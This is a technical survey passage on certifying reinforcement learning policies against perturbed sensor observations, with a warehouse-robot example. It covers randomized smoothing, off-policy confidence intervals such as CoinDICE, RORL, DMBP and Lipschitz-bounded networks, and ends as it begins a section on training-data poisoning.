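Work on single agents suggests a way to train a policy that both performs well and has certificates. *Breaking the Barrier* attributes the poor performance of earlier smoothed agents to adding smoothing only after training. Its method for discrete actions, S-DQN, trains a denoiser network to remove noise from an observation before an existing Q-network processes it. In the paper's tests, agents trained for smoothing earned on average 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed agents under the strongest attack.

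That research also shows that testing smoothed agents requires attacks designed for them. On Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered an S-DQN agent's score only from 34 to 32, while a version that accounted for the smoothing noise lowered it to 6.6.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, had the same difficulty as Ahmed in combining a radius loss with reinforcement learning. Adding the loss directly to Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they train two networks. A reference network learns the task in the ordinary way with noisy observations. The main network learns to choose the same actions, while an extra loss widens the gap between its two highest Q-values, which determines the certified radius in their analysis.

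This resembles the distillation that failed on the grid, except that in the algorithm as printed, the main network learns from situations it reaches itself. On Atari games, Wang, Moore and colleagues finished training the reference network, then trained a copy of it with the extra loss for another million steps. The copy's performance dropped at first but soon recovered. This result fits Ahmed's explanation of the failure, although it comes from different tasks with only one agent.

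Wang, Moore and colleagues also measured the average return that policy smoothing can guarantee for a given attack budget, which is more useful than a mean radius. On a version of CartPole, their method doubled this guarantee compared with training on noisy observations alone. The gains on Atari games were smaller, and training took about twice as long in most tests. A team could be judged the same way, with the attack budget covering all its robots, and a policy that always waits would then score badly.

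## How can a reward guarantee be computed from a fixed dataset?

Return certificates normally require access to the environment, unlike action certificates. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yao and Du, 2023) combines randomized smoothing with off-policy evaluation to certify a return from a fixed dataset, but its proof has gaps. A looser bound that uses only the estimated mean return avoids most of these gaps if the dataset covers what the smoothed policy would do.

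### Certifying actions at logged observations

The warehouse owner can compute certified radii at logged observations by counting votes, as before. To smooth Q-values, the owner also needs the range of the network's outputs. Wu and colleagues estimate this range from a finite set of valid states and clip the outputs to it. The owner can take these states from the logs.

These radii also certify a return if the warehouse is deterministic and the new policy would choose the logged action at every step of some logged episode, with each choice certified against errors up to 5 centimetres. An attack within that limit cannot change the episode, so the logged return is guaranteed from that starting state. Such episodes are rare. If a policy has an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing with the log at each step, it matches all of a 200-step episode about once in 29,000 episodes.

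Other return certificates need new episodes, including the September 2026 method of Li and colleagues.

### Reweighting the logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return by reweighting old episodes instead of running new ones. The simplest version, importance sampling, multiplies each logged return by the probability that the new policy would take the logged actions, divided by the probability that the old policy took them. If the old policy chose between two aisles with equal probability and the new one picks the left aisle 90 percent of the time, a left turn gets a weight of 1.8 and a right turn 0.2.

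Over a whole episode these weights multiply, and a few episodes soon dominate the estimate. When the steps are independent, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the average squared weight for an episode as the one-step average, here 1.64, raised to the power of the number of steps. After 10 steps it is 141, so 10,000 logged episodes are worth about 71 episodes of the new policy. After 50 steps it is 55 billion. For a team the weights also multiply across robots, so four robots acting for 10 steps each are as hard to evaluate as one robot acting for 40.

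A different ratio avoids the product. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted, and let d^D(s, a) be the share of the dataset with that state and action. The density ratio is

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a),

and the average of w(s, a) × r over the dataset equals the policy's value, (1 − γ) times its expected discounted return. Suppose 80 percent of logged steps are in a wide aisle with an average reward of 0.2, and 20 percent are in a narrow aisle with an average reward of 1. If the new policy would split its time equally, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, and its value is 0.6, compared with an average of 0.36 in the logs. With γ = 0.99 this is a discounted return of 60.

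### The CoinDICE interval

The difficulty is that d^π is unknown. Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, find the ratio from a balance condition. The time a policy spends in a state must equal the time it starts there plus the discounted time it arrives from elsewhere, and the logs show which states lead where. The method fits a ratio w and a Q-function together by averaging

(1 − γ)Q(s₀, a₀) + w(s, a)[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

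over the data, where s₀ is a starting state and the new policy chooses a₀ and a′. If Q is correct, the term in square brackets averages zero and the first term gives the value. If w is correct, the Q terms cancel and leave the average of w × r. The method does not need to know how the old policy chose its actions.

CoinDICE computes a confidence interval by slightly reweighting the logged transitions and finding the lowest and highest values this can produce. For n transitions, the f-divergence between the new weights and equal weights can be at most ξ/n. With ξ = 3.84, the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches 95 percent as the dataset grows, if the transitions are independent and the fitted solution is unique.

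A second theorem covers finite datasets. For 10,000 transitions and 95 percent confidence, it requires ξ of about 430, even for the simplest function classes and with its constants ignored. The resulting interval is more than ten times as wide as the large-sample one, and large neural networks make it wider still. Dai and colleagues therefore used the large-sample version in their experiments, so those intervals are approximate.

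CoinDICE repeated each experiment 200 times to check how often its intervals contained the true value. On the small games FrozenLake and Taxi, its intervals were narrower and more accurate than those based on importance sampling. On Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, its intervals contained the true value less often than intended, probably because the optimisation had not fully converged. The "true value" for Reacher was the median estimate from many networks trained on logged data rather than a return measured in the environment, so the test could not detect an error that all the networks shared.

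Other intervals have similar conditions. Doubly robust estimators also combine a ratio with a Q-function, and *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that their standard intervals are valid if the errors in both shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the amount of data. To meet this condition, each error must fall by more than half when the amount of data grows sixteenfold. An owner with one year of logs cannot check this directly.

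### One interval for each noise draw

Yao and Du use CoinDICE to evaluate a smoothed policy. Their algorithm draws a series of Gaussian noise, adds it to the observations on which the policy acts, and runs CoinDICE to get an interval for the resulting policy. It does this m times and averages the lower ends. It then subtracts an allowance for having tried only m noise draws. If all the intervals have width W, the allowance is

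W√(ln(1/q) / 2m),

where q is the permitted probability of error. With lower ends of 0.90, widths of 0.10, m = 100 and q = 0.05, the allowance is 0.012 and the bound is 0.888.

This bound applies to the smoothed policy without an attacker. The earlier percentile formula accounts for the attack by converting a percentile p of returns under attack into a lower percentile p′ of returns without one. Yao and Du sort the m estimated values and use a binomial calculation to find one that is below the p′-th percentile with the chosen confidence.

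Running CoinDICE m times is slow, so they also propose averaging the m noisy policies into one stochastic policy and evaluating that once. They justify this by assuming a linear environment, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, but even then the return is not linear in the policy. Suppose a robot makes two turns and earns 1 only if both are in the same direction. Always turning left and always turning right each earn 1, but the average of these two policies, which picks each turn by coin toss, earns 0.5 on average. This environment is linear, as is any with finitely many states and actions, because each state-action pair can have its own feature.

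The proof wrongly treats the fitted Q-function, the density ratio and the data weights as the same for every noisy policy, but CoinDICE fits them separately for each one. The shortcut is still useful because a smoothed robot draws fresh noise at every step, so it follows a single policy with random actions. Averaging over many noise draws approximates that policy's action probabilities, and one run of CoinDICE can then estimate the policy's mean return.

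### Interval lengths on three tasks

Yao and Du tested the method on CartPole, Reacher and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They collected data with several policies and used it to train a new policy with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method. They then computed intervals for the value per step. The intervals were about as long as those from CROP, which can run the policy, and shrank as the number of logged episodes increased. Training the policy with conservative Q-learning (CQL), another offline method, instead of BCQ made little difference.

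One CartPole policy was trained on a dataset in which an attack had altered some of the observations but not the actions, rewards or next states. Its interval was 0.0161 long, compared with 0.0648 for the policy trained on clean data.

The guarantee is the interval's lower end, so a shorter interval doesn't necessarily mean a higher guarantee. An interval from 0.300 to 0.316 is a quarter as long as one from 0.900 to 0.965, but it guarantees only a third as much reward. In this experiment, the policy with the shorter interval earned less per step. Yao and Du attribute the lower reward to a trade-off between performance and tolerance of attacks. But the interval's length measures uncertainty about the policy's value, not how much an attack could lower it, so a policy that fails in the same way every time can have a very short interval.

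The reward scale adds to the difficulty. Yao and Du give an average reward per step of 1.0 for CartPole, 4.176 for HalfCheetah and 0.0967 for Reacher. A CartPole agent earns 1 at every step until the pole falls, so its average over completed steps is 1 whether it balances the pole for ten steps or two hundred.

### Gaps in the proof

The allowance for m noise draws comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the range of values that different noise draws could produce. Yao and Du instead use the width of each draw's confidence interval. Suppose the first noise value sends the robot into one of two aisles with equal probability, and the resulting policies are worth 0 and 1. With a large dataset, CoinDICE could give each policy an interval 0.01 wide. For m = 100 and q = 0.05, the printed formula then gives an allowance of 0.001, while the correct allowance, based on the full range of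 1, is 0.12. With the printed allowance, the lower bound exceeds the true mean of 0.5 about 46 percent of the time, even if every interval is correct.

All m intervals must also be correct at once. If each is correct with probability c₂, Yao and Du give the joint probability as c₂^m, which is only 37 percent for c₂ = 0.999 and m = 1,000. This formula assumes that the intervals fail independently, although they all come from the same dataset. A Bonferroni correction avoids that assumption, but 95 percent joint confidence then requires 99.995 percent confidence per draw, which makes the large-sample intervals roughly twice as wide as they would be at 95 percent per draw.

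The most serious gap is that the percentile step needs the returns of individual episodes, while CoinDICE estimates averages. Suppose a smoothed robot earns 100 in 90 percent of its episodes and 0 in the rest, because a shelf is sometimes in the way. The estimated average is about 90 for every noise draw, so any percentile of these averages is also about 90. In the earlier example with one attacked agent, where ε√H/σ ≈ 1.41, the formula bounds the median return under attack by the 7.9th percentile of returns without an attack. The 7.9th percentile of this robot's episode returns is 0, but using the averages would give about 90. An attack of this size can raise the failure rate to as much as 55 percent, which would make the median return 0.

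*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate the full distribution of the new policy's returns. To estimate the probability of a return of at most x, the method adds up the importance weights of the logged episodes whose return was at most x and divides by the total number of logged episodes. In the two-aisle example, suppose that half of 1,000 logged episodes turned right and failed. Each of these 500 episodes has a weight of 0.2, so the new policy's estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 10 percent. The method also gives a confidence band for the whole distribution, which provides a lower bound on any percentile.

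Chandak and colleagues' method requires the old policy's action probabilities. It also multiplies weights over the episode, so it suits tasks with few decisions. The owner would also have to estimate the smoothed policy's action probabilities by running the network on many noisy copies of every logged observation. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) shortens the product by reweighting segments of a few steps, and gives a range that should contain a new episode's return with a chosen probability. Its accuracy depends on estimated density ratios.

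### A bound that needs only the mean

A valid certificate is possible without the distribution of returns. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100. At the end of each episode, toss a coin that shows heads with probability equal to the return divided by 100. The overall probability of heads is then the mean return divided by 100. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues about the probability of reaching a threshold also applies to the probability of heads, so if the mean without an attack is at least M, the mean under attack is at least

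100 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(M/100) − ε√H/σ).

For the robot with a mean of 90, this gives a guarantee of 45, which matches the failure rate of 55 percent. If CoinDICE shows only that the mean is at least 85, the guarantee is 35. One interval is enough, so there is no need to allow for m draws or compute a joint confidence. If most returns are close to the mean, the percentiles would give a better guarantee, but this bound needs only the interval on the mean that off-policy evaluation provides.

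The guarantee still has the weaknesses of CoinDICE's confidence interval. It also requires a fixed number of steps H, because an attacker who can act forever has an unlimited total budget. CoinDICE, however, estimates discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. With γ = 0.99 and no negative rewards, the rewards after step 500 contribute at most 0.7 percent of the maximum possible value, so one can subtract that amount from the mean and set H = 500.

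### When the policy leaves the logs

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that evaluating a policy requires coverage only along that policy's own path, and suggests using the resulting estimate to decide whether to deploy the policy. An attacker can change that path, and with it the coverage required. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) shows how coverage affects the error of least-squares estimates of the Q-function. For large datasets, the main error term is proportional to √(C/n), where C measures coverage and n is the number of samples. In the tabular case, C is the sum of d^π(s, a)² / d^D(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where d^π is the distribution of pairs the policy visits and d^D is their distribution in the dataset.

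In the earlier example, the new policy spends 20 percent of its time in a narrow aisle that makes up 0.1 percent of the logs. Treating the rest of the warehouse as one region gives C ≈ 41. If an attack raises the time in that aisle to 60 percent, C is about 360, and estimating the attacked policy's return to the same accuracy takes nine times as much data. If the logs contain no data from the aisle, C is infinite.

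Smoothing reduces this problem because its bound uses only the smoothed policy's returns without an attack, so the logs don't need to cover the attacked policy. They must still cover the unusual actions that the noise makes the robot take. Suppose noise sends the robot into an unlogged aisle in 1 percent of episodes. An attack of the strength in the example can raise this to 18 percent. A fitted Q-function might assign the aisle a high value that no data support, which would make the certificate wrong.

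The safe approach is to assume the worst return whenever the policy takes an unlogged action. For the robot with a mean of at least 85, a 1 percent gap lowers this figure to at worst 84 and the guarantee from 35 to 34, so a small gap is acceptable if the owner accounts for it. When a transition is missing from the logs, Chen and colleagues' argument shows only that some of the new policy's episodes cannot appear there. In this example, the other 99 percent still can. They are therefore too pessimistic in stating that one missing transition makes the two policies' episode distributions mutually singular, meaning that they do not overlap at all.

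### Assuming smoothness instead

*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the Q-function cannot change faster than a known rate η. If a logged state-action pair has a value of at least 50 and η = 2 per metre, a pair half a metre away has a value of at least 49. Each logged pair implies a lower and an upper bound at every point, and the tightest interval there runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound.

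The method starts with wide bounds for the logged pairs. It then updates each pair's lower bound to its reward plus γ times the lower bound at the next state, and does the same for the upper bounds. Each round can only tighten them, so a user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. The final gap is at most

2ηρ / (1 − γ),

where ρ is the largest distance from any possible state-action pair to the nearest logged one. With η = 2, ρ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the gap is at most 4, on a scale from 0 to 20 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

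These bounds do not require independent transitions or a fitted density ratio, and they hold with certainty if the assumptions do. But the environment must be deterministic, and the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving ρ takes about 16 times as much data in four dimensions. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 readings and 6 control inputs, it would take about 8 million times as much if the data filled all 23 dimensions.

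The logs also don't determine η, because the true Q-function could spike sharply between any two logged points. Tang and colleagues derive an upper limit on η from how quickly rewards and next states change, but it is finite only if γ times the rate at which next states change is below 1. If two robots that start 1 centimetre apart end the step 1.02 centimetres apart, the limit is infinite for γ = 0.99 and 32 times the rate at which rewards change for γ = 0.95. In a test on an HIV treatment simulator, the researchers lowered γ to 0.75 to get a reasonable limit.

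They estimate both rates from the steepest changes in the data, which tends to make η too small. If a lower bound then exceeds an upper bound, η must be too small, so they increase it by 10 percent and try again. An η that passes this check may still be too small. Nobody can state the probability that it is, unlike the error probability of a confidence interval, which is known if the interval's assumptions hold.

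Tang and colleagues did not consider attacks, but action certificates would fit into their update. Suppose the lower bounds at a logged next state are 60 for driving forward and 55 for stopping. The update uses 60 if a certificate shows that the policy drives forward despite any permitted error, and 55 if an error could make it stop. This needs certificates only at logged states and covers an attacker who acts at every step. But η must then apply to the value under attack. That value can jump at the edge of a certified region, where a tiny change in the state gives the attacker another action to choose from. Averaging actions over noise removes such jumps from the policy's action probabilities but would require a different update.

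### Offline evaluation since 2023

No study from 2024 to December 2026 appears to use a fixed dataset to compute a return guarantee under perturbed observations. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) attacks the observations of policies trained offline, but measures the damage by running the policies in a test environment. One of its attacks uses a Q-function trained on data that the victim policy collected in that environment.

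*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds the worst-case value when the next-state probabilities may differ from those in the data by a limited factor. An observation attack also changes these probabilities, but usually not by a limited factor. For example, if a false reading makes a robot turn left instead of driving forward, it reaches a cell that driving forward had zero probability of reaching, and no factor can make that probability positive.

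*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) evaluates policies from logs that record a noisy version of each action, and uses the next state to infer the true action. This method corrects errors in the dataset, whereas an observation attack happens after deployment. The warehouse owner could face both problems, because a worn sensor that misleads the new policy may also have recorded false readings in the logs. A certificate computed around those readings would be centred on the wrong observations.

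## Can a policy be trained for certified robustness without touching the environment?

This is only partly possible. Logged data is enough to enlarge a policy's certified radii at the logged observations, because those radii depend only on the network. Judging whether the certified actions are good, and choosing which of several trained policies to install, normally requires new episodes. As of December 2026, no published method appears to train a policy for observation certificates entirely from a fixed dataset. The closest is SortRL (2024), which trains on stored decisions from a teacher that had learned by trial and error.

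### What the logs can and cannot supply

Suppose the warehouse owner only wants a policy that imitates the logged actions. This is ordinary classification, with observations as inputs and actions as labels, so certified training methods from image recognition apply directly. In the common form that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the loss is

κ × (loss on the clean input) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the provable worst case).

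With two actions, a margin of m in favour of the logged action gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)). If the clean margin at a logged observation is 1 and bound propagation can only prove that it stays above −0.5, the clean loss is 0.31 and the worst-case loss is 0.97. Training raises the lower bound, and once it is positive, the robot provably takes the logged action for every reading within the permitted perturbation. The weight κ on the clean loss starts at 1 and falls as the permitted perturbation grows, so the network learns the task first.

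A policy trained to imitate the logs will usually do no better than the policy that produced them. Improving on that policy requires estimating the value of other actions. Robustness to attack also requires estimating the value, in the true state, of whatever action a false reading triggers. If the old policy always drove forward at some point in an aisle, the logs don't show what happens when a robot stops there.

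*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* proves that, for a fixed policy, the attacker's optimal value is the negative of the agent's worst-case value. The agent's own Q-function can therefore replace a separately trained attacker, which removes one need for interaction with the environment. But the method still collects new episodes to learn that Q-function, and the paper treats offline training as out of scope.

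The same paper gives an example of why the states reached after an error matter. An agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one, and in fog it should take the wide one. A smoothness loss only keeps the agent's action stable, so it cannot produce this preference. The agent has to learn how bad a misstep is on each bridge, and logs from a careful driver may contain no missteps.

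### RORL

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, tried to fill in the missing values cautiously. They first attacked a policy trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) on a simulated walking task. The CQL Q-values changed sharply between neighbouring observations, and even small perturbations reduced the policy's reward. Their method trains ten Q-networks and a policy on the logs, with extra losses for states near the logged ones.

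For a logged state s and action a, the algorithm finds the state ŝ that maximizes a loss within a ball around s, where each reading may change by up to ε. With δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), the loss is (1 − τ)δ² when δ is positive and τδ² when it is negative, with τ at most 0.5. If τ = 0.2, overestimating the value at ŝ by 2 gives a loss of 3.2, while underestimating it by 2 gives 0.8. The loss penalizes overestimates more because a policy favors actions with high values.

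A second loss smooths the policy. It works like Zhang and colleagues' regularizer, but measures the change in action probabilities with the Jeffreys divergence, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions.

Smoothing Q-values can be dangerous at the edge of the data. Suppose the logs show robots driving safely 10 centimetres from the edge of a loading dock, where driving on has a Q-value of 8. Smoothing pulls the value of the same action just past the edge towards 8, although a robot there would fall. RORL therefore lowers values around the data. It samples a state ŝ from the ball, takes the current policy's action there, and computes the standard deviation u of the ten Q-values. Each network's target is its own current value minus u. If the ten values average 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, each network's target is 1.5 below its current value. The penalty is almost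 zero where the networks agree.

This penalty is meant for a robot that is actually at ŝ. If only the reading is false, the robot is still at s, and the relevant value is the chosen action's value at s.

On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In 2022 results with clean observations, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 datasets from simulated walking, hopping and running robots. EDAC, the best earlier method, averaged 82.9 with up to 50 Q-networks on some tasks, but 71.2 when limited to ten. CQL averaged 70.2. For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues trained RORL with larger perturbations, between 0.01 and 0.07 instead of between 0.001 and 0.01, so the policies they attacked are not the ones that averaged 85.7.

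The attacks changed each normalised reading by up to 0.3. On the three datasets tested, RORL withstood all five kinds of attack better than EDAC and a simpler ensemble method. Two of the attacks were weak because they only tried 50 random perturbations and kept the worst. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, and if a policy's output responded linearly and equally to all of them, the best of 50 random tries would produce only about 31 percent of the largest possible change. Two other attacks followed gradients from 20 starting points and did more damage.

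Yang and colleagues also removed each loss in turn on one walking dataset. Deliberate underestimation mattered most and Q-value smoothing least. Policy smoothing helped particularly against perturbations above 0.2.

### What RORL's theorem proves

The theorem covers a simplified version of RORL in an environment whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features φ(s, a). Least squares fits the Q-function, and the method subtracts an uncertainty penalty

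Γ(s, a) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The matrix Λ grows with the amount of data in each feature direction. RORL's smoothing loss adds a term to Λ, computed from the feature differences between logged states and their perturbed copies. If these differences span every feature direction for at least one logged pair, Λ is invertible even if the logs contain no data in some directions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the learned policy's expected return falls short of the optimal policy's by at most the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. This sum is smaller than the corresponding sum for PBRL, an earlier method that RORL extends.

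The result compares returns without an attacker, so it doesn't certify observation robustness. A policy could match the optimal return and still change its action at the slightest perturbation, like the policy in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example. The theorem also doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments.

Smoothing can shrink the penalty without any new rewards or transitions in the logs, so even the comparison with PBRL needs care. With a single feature, φ = 1 and β = 1, a Λ of 4 gives a penalty of 0.5. If smoothing adds 5 to Λ, the penalty falls to 0.33. The smaller penalty is justified only if β is large enough to cover any error the smoothing introduces.

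One could still run bound propagation on a trained RORL policy at logged observations. Because the policy outputs continuous torques in these tasks, this would prove a range for each torque rather than prove that the action stays fixed.

### Repairing the observation instead of the policy

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) leaves the policy unchanged and tries to recover the true state with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. At each time step, the model receives the perturbed observation, the agent's last action and its own estimates of earlier states. It estimates the current state 50 times in parallel and passes the average to the policy, which can come from any offline method. If a robot was 60 centimetres from a shelf and drove 20 centimetres towards it, the model can move an implausible reading of 55 centimetres closer to 40.

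Each of the model's state estimates influences the next, so errors can build up. Ordinary training would give the model the true earlier states from the logs, which it won't have in use. Yang and Xu therefore train it on stretches of logged episodes using its own earlier estimates, and add up the errors over each stretch. The model can also fill in missing readings when a sensor fails.

The DMBP paper reports that its method makes existing offline policies much more robust to noise and attacks. It derives the training loss mathematically, but the derivation does not limit how far an attacker can move the method's estimate of the true state. Such a limit would make certificates possible. For example, if the estimate were always within 5 centimetres of the true state, a policy with a certified radius of 6 centimetres at that state would keep its action. Without a limit, the policy's certificate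 does not cover the policy and DMBP together. DMBP also gives a memoryless policy a memory by storing estimates, so a certificate for a whole episode would have to bound the errors in those estimates too.

DMBP also needs some advance knowledge of the noise. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), users must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each size and type of noise. That paper combines DMBP with a forecasting model that first removes constant offsets from the readings. It reports the best results after trying a range of DMBP settings in the test environment, which the warehouse owner cannot do. *ADG* (2025) adds that DMBP assumes clean training data, so a sensor that was already faulty when the logs were recorded would undermine it.

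The two defences in *Towards Robust Policy* resemble RORL's smoothing losses, and the evidence for them is also purely empirical. One penalises changes in the policy's action under attack, and the other changes in Q-values. Averaged over tasks, datasets and attacks, the action penalty raised the normalised score from 0.53 to 0.57, and the Q-value penalty raised it to 0.55. The paper reports gains of 11 and 10 percent, but these scores correspond to gains of about 8 and 4 percent. On the datasets with the lowest returns, the action penalty reduced the mean score under both attacks guided by Q-functions, from 20.99 to 18.94 under one and from 17.79 to 17.16 under the other.

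### Networks with a built-in limit

A Lipschitz-bounded network has a fixed limit on how quickly its outputs can change. Suppose each action's score changes by at most L per unit of change in the observation, and the best action leads the second-best by a margin m. An error of length ε can lower the best score by at most Lε and raise any other by at most Lε, so the best action stays ahead as long as ε is less than

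m / (2L).

If the warehouse robot scores "forward" at 8 and "stop" at 7, and L is 2 per metre, its certified radius is 25 centimetres.

This suits offline training because L is a property of the network, so the formula holds at any observation, logged or not. A deployed robot can compute the radius at its current observation from a single network evaluation, with no sampling error. Training still affects where the margins are large. If the radius at a logged observation is 25 centimetres, an observation 10 centimetres away has a radius of at least 15 centimetres, but far from the logged observations the margin may be close to zero.

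In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) built SortRL on a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 when the perturbation limit applies to each input separately. Each unit adds a learned offset to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed and positive, and they add up to at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, no absolute value and no entry in the sorted list changes by more than ε, so the weighted sum can't either. The same argument applies to every layer, so no action score changes by more than ε, and the certified radius is at least half the gap between the two highest scores.

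The training data consist of 50,000 or 100,000 states, each paired with the action a teacher chose. One loss rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher. Another widens the student's margin, up to a set threshold, in states where it already agrees. The network's outputs drift upwards from layer to layer unless training subtracts each layer's average. That average is easier to estimate from a fixed dataset than while a learning agent keeps changing which states it visits.

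On four Atari games, the students had certificates for more than 99.6 percent of their actions against changes of one brightness level out of 255. They also performed well without an attack. In RoadRunner, the student scored 43,697, compared with 43,390 for a standard agent. In an empirical test with attacks that changed brightness by up to five levels, it scored 40,905, while the best competing method scored 31,545.

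So training on a fixed set of decisions does not always fail as it did for Ahmed's four robots. However, Nie and colleagues trained their teachers online and ran the students in the games to measure the share of actions that were certified. An owner could instead use a teacher trained offline and measure the share at logged observations, but that would not show how many actions are certified at the observations the new policy encounters when it runs.

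The limit L also has to suit the task. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained policies online to swing up a pendulum and play Pong. With L = 4, the pendulum policy scored −157 without an attack, compared with −153 for an unrestricted policy, but it kept the pendulum upright under a small attack that made the unrestricted policy fail. Lowering L to 3 harmed performance, probably because controlling a pendulum well requires abrupt changes in torque.

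How a network enforces the limit matters too. A common method, spectral normalization, limits each layer separately. The product of these limits can be far above the network's true sensitivity, so the network becomes much smoother than necessary. In Pong, spectrally normalized networks never learned to win with L at 20 or below, while networks using a more flexible design called the Sandwich layer could win with L = 10.

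A certificate can be valid even when the action it certifies is bad. Suppose an offline-trained network scores an unlogged turn at 9 and the two logged actions at 5, but the turn's true value is 2. With L = 2 per metre, the margin of 4 certifies the turn against observation errors of up to a metre. Widening the margin during training would only make the policy keep choosing the turn under larger errors.

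### Choosing the final policy

Training usually produces many candidate policies, with different values of L, penalty weights or stopping times. Kaulen and colleagues found that such choices matter in image classification. They tuned certified training methods over the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and often found settings that beat the published ones on both. After this tuning, the progress reported in recent years also looked smaller.

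An image classifier's developer can measure both clean and certified accuracy on stored images. The warehouse owner can measure the certified share of actions at logged observations, but has to estimate the clean return by off-policy evaluation, for example with density ratios. If ten equally good policies had independent estimation errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would be 7.7 points too high on average. Choosing a policy with one part of the logs and evaluating it with another removes this bias, but leaves less data for each step.

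The risk-averse training studied by Li and colleagues presents the same difficulty, because certified returns increase with risk aversion only up to a point. Someone training offline would have to find that point from the logs.

### Are offline policies more fragile?

The most direct comparison of offline and online training concerns faulty actions rather than false observations. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) scaled the torques of simulated legged robots up or down by as much as 30 percent, or 50 percent for the four-legged Ant. They searched for the most damaging scaling and kept it constant throughout each episode. The table shows the average reward of three offline methods, trained on expert data, and of three online methods.

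| Robot | Offline, normal | Offline, attacked | Online, normal | Online, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 | 376 | 3,039 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 | 595 | 7,187 | 4,180 |
| Ant | 4,467 | −1,280 | 5,641 | 1,427 |

On Hopper, the offline and online policies both lost about 85 percent of their reward. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies lost 94 percent and the online ones 42 percent. The offline HalfCheetah policies were much better to begin with, so part of the difference could come from a faster gait that is easier to upset.

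The training data mattered as well. Offline HalfCheetah policies trained on data from a less skilled policy scored 5,536 without an attack and 3,281 under attack, a loss of 41 percent. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the data's broader coverage of states and actions. If they are right, narrow expert data may explain more of the fragility than offline training itself, though these policies were also slower.

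Altering the logged actions to imitate the attack did not help. HalfCheetah policies trained on such data averaged only 857 even without an attack. The altered logs paired each new action with the reward and next state of the old one, so they described transitions that never happened. A training method can change what the policy sees without causing this problem, as long as it keeps the true state, action, reward and next state, because the logged transition then remains correct.

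Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. Conservative offline methods keep a policy close to the logged actions. This is compatible with smoothing the policy against sensor noise, but compensating for a weak motor may require actions that are absent from the logs. Ayabe et al. therefore train the policy offline and then fine-tune it in the environment with faulty actions.

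Attacks on observations hurt offline policies. On the walking task in *Towards Robust Policy*, the strongest attack on each of the three offline methods lowered scores by 41, 68 and 75 percent, while random noise lowered them by at most 2 percent. These figures don't show that offline training made the policies more fragile without a comparison to online policies under the same attacks.

### Training a team from logs

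A limited literature search found no method that trains a team offline to withstand perturbed observations, with or without certificates. Action certificates would extend easily to teams, since each robot could train its own Lipschitz-bounded network on its own logged observations. The smallest of the robots' certified radii would then apply to the joint action at each step.

Values are harder to learn because the logs contain few steps on which several robots make mistakes at once. Suppose each of four robots independently took an unusual action on 5 percent of 100,000 logged steps. Exactly one robot would do so on about 17,100 steps, exactly two on about 1,350, exactly three on about 48, and all four on fewer than one. An attacker who perturbs every robot's observation can cause all four mistakes at once, and the logs contain almost no data on what happens next.

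Training each robot separately can cause a failure even without an attacker. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wide aisle. In half of the logged encounters, both robots stopped and then steered towards the same wall, either north or south. In every successful pass, the robots took opposite sides, and each robot took the north side as often as the south.

Each robot's own log then contains successful passes along both walls, so separate training may send both robots to the north wall, where they block each other. If both networks choose north by a wide margin, their certificates guarantee that small sensor errors will not break the deadlock. Training on the robots' logged actions as pairs would avoid this, because only pairs with opposite choices succeeded.

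## Do guarantees against poisoned training data cover perturbed observations?

Guarantees against poisoned training data do not cover perturbed observations. They limit how far a policy's actions or return can shift when an attacker alters the dataset before training, but they assume that the trained policy then receives correct observations. A robot with the strongest possible poisoning guarantee can still change its action when a sensor is off by a few centimetres. Guarantees against perturbed observations don't cover poisoning either, because a policy with a large certified radius may have learned the wrong action from forged logs. Researchers have certified classifiers against both threats together since at least 2020, but as of December 2026 no published method appears to do this for reinforcement learning.

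### Two guarantees with similar names

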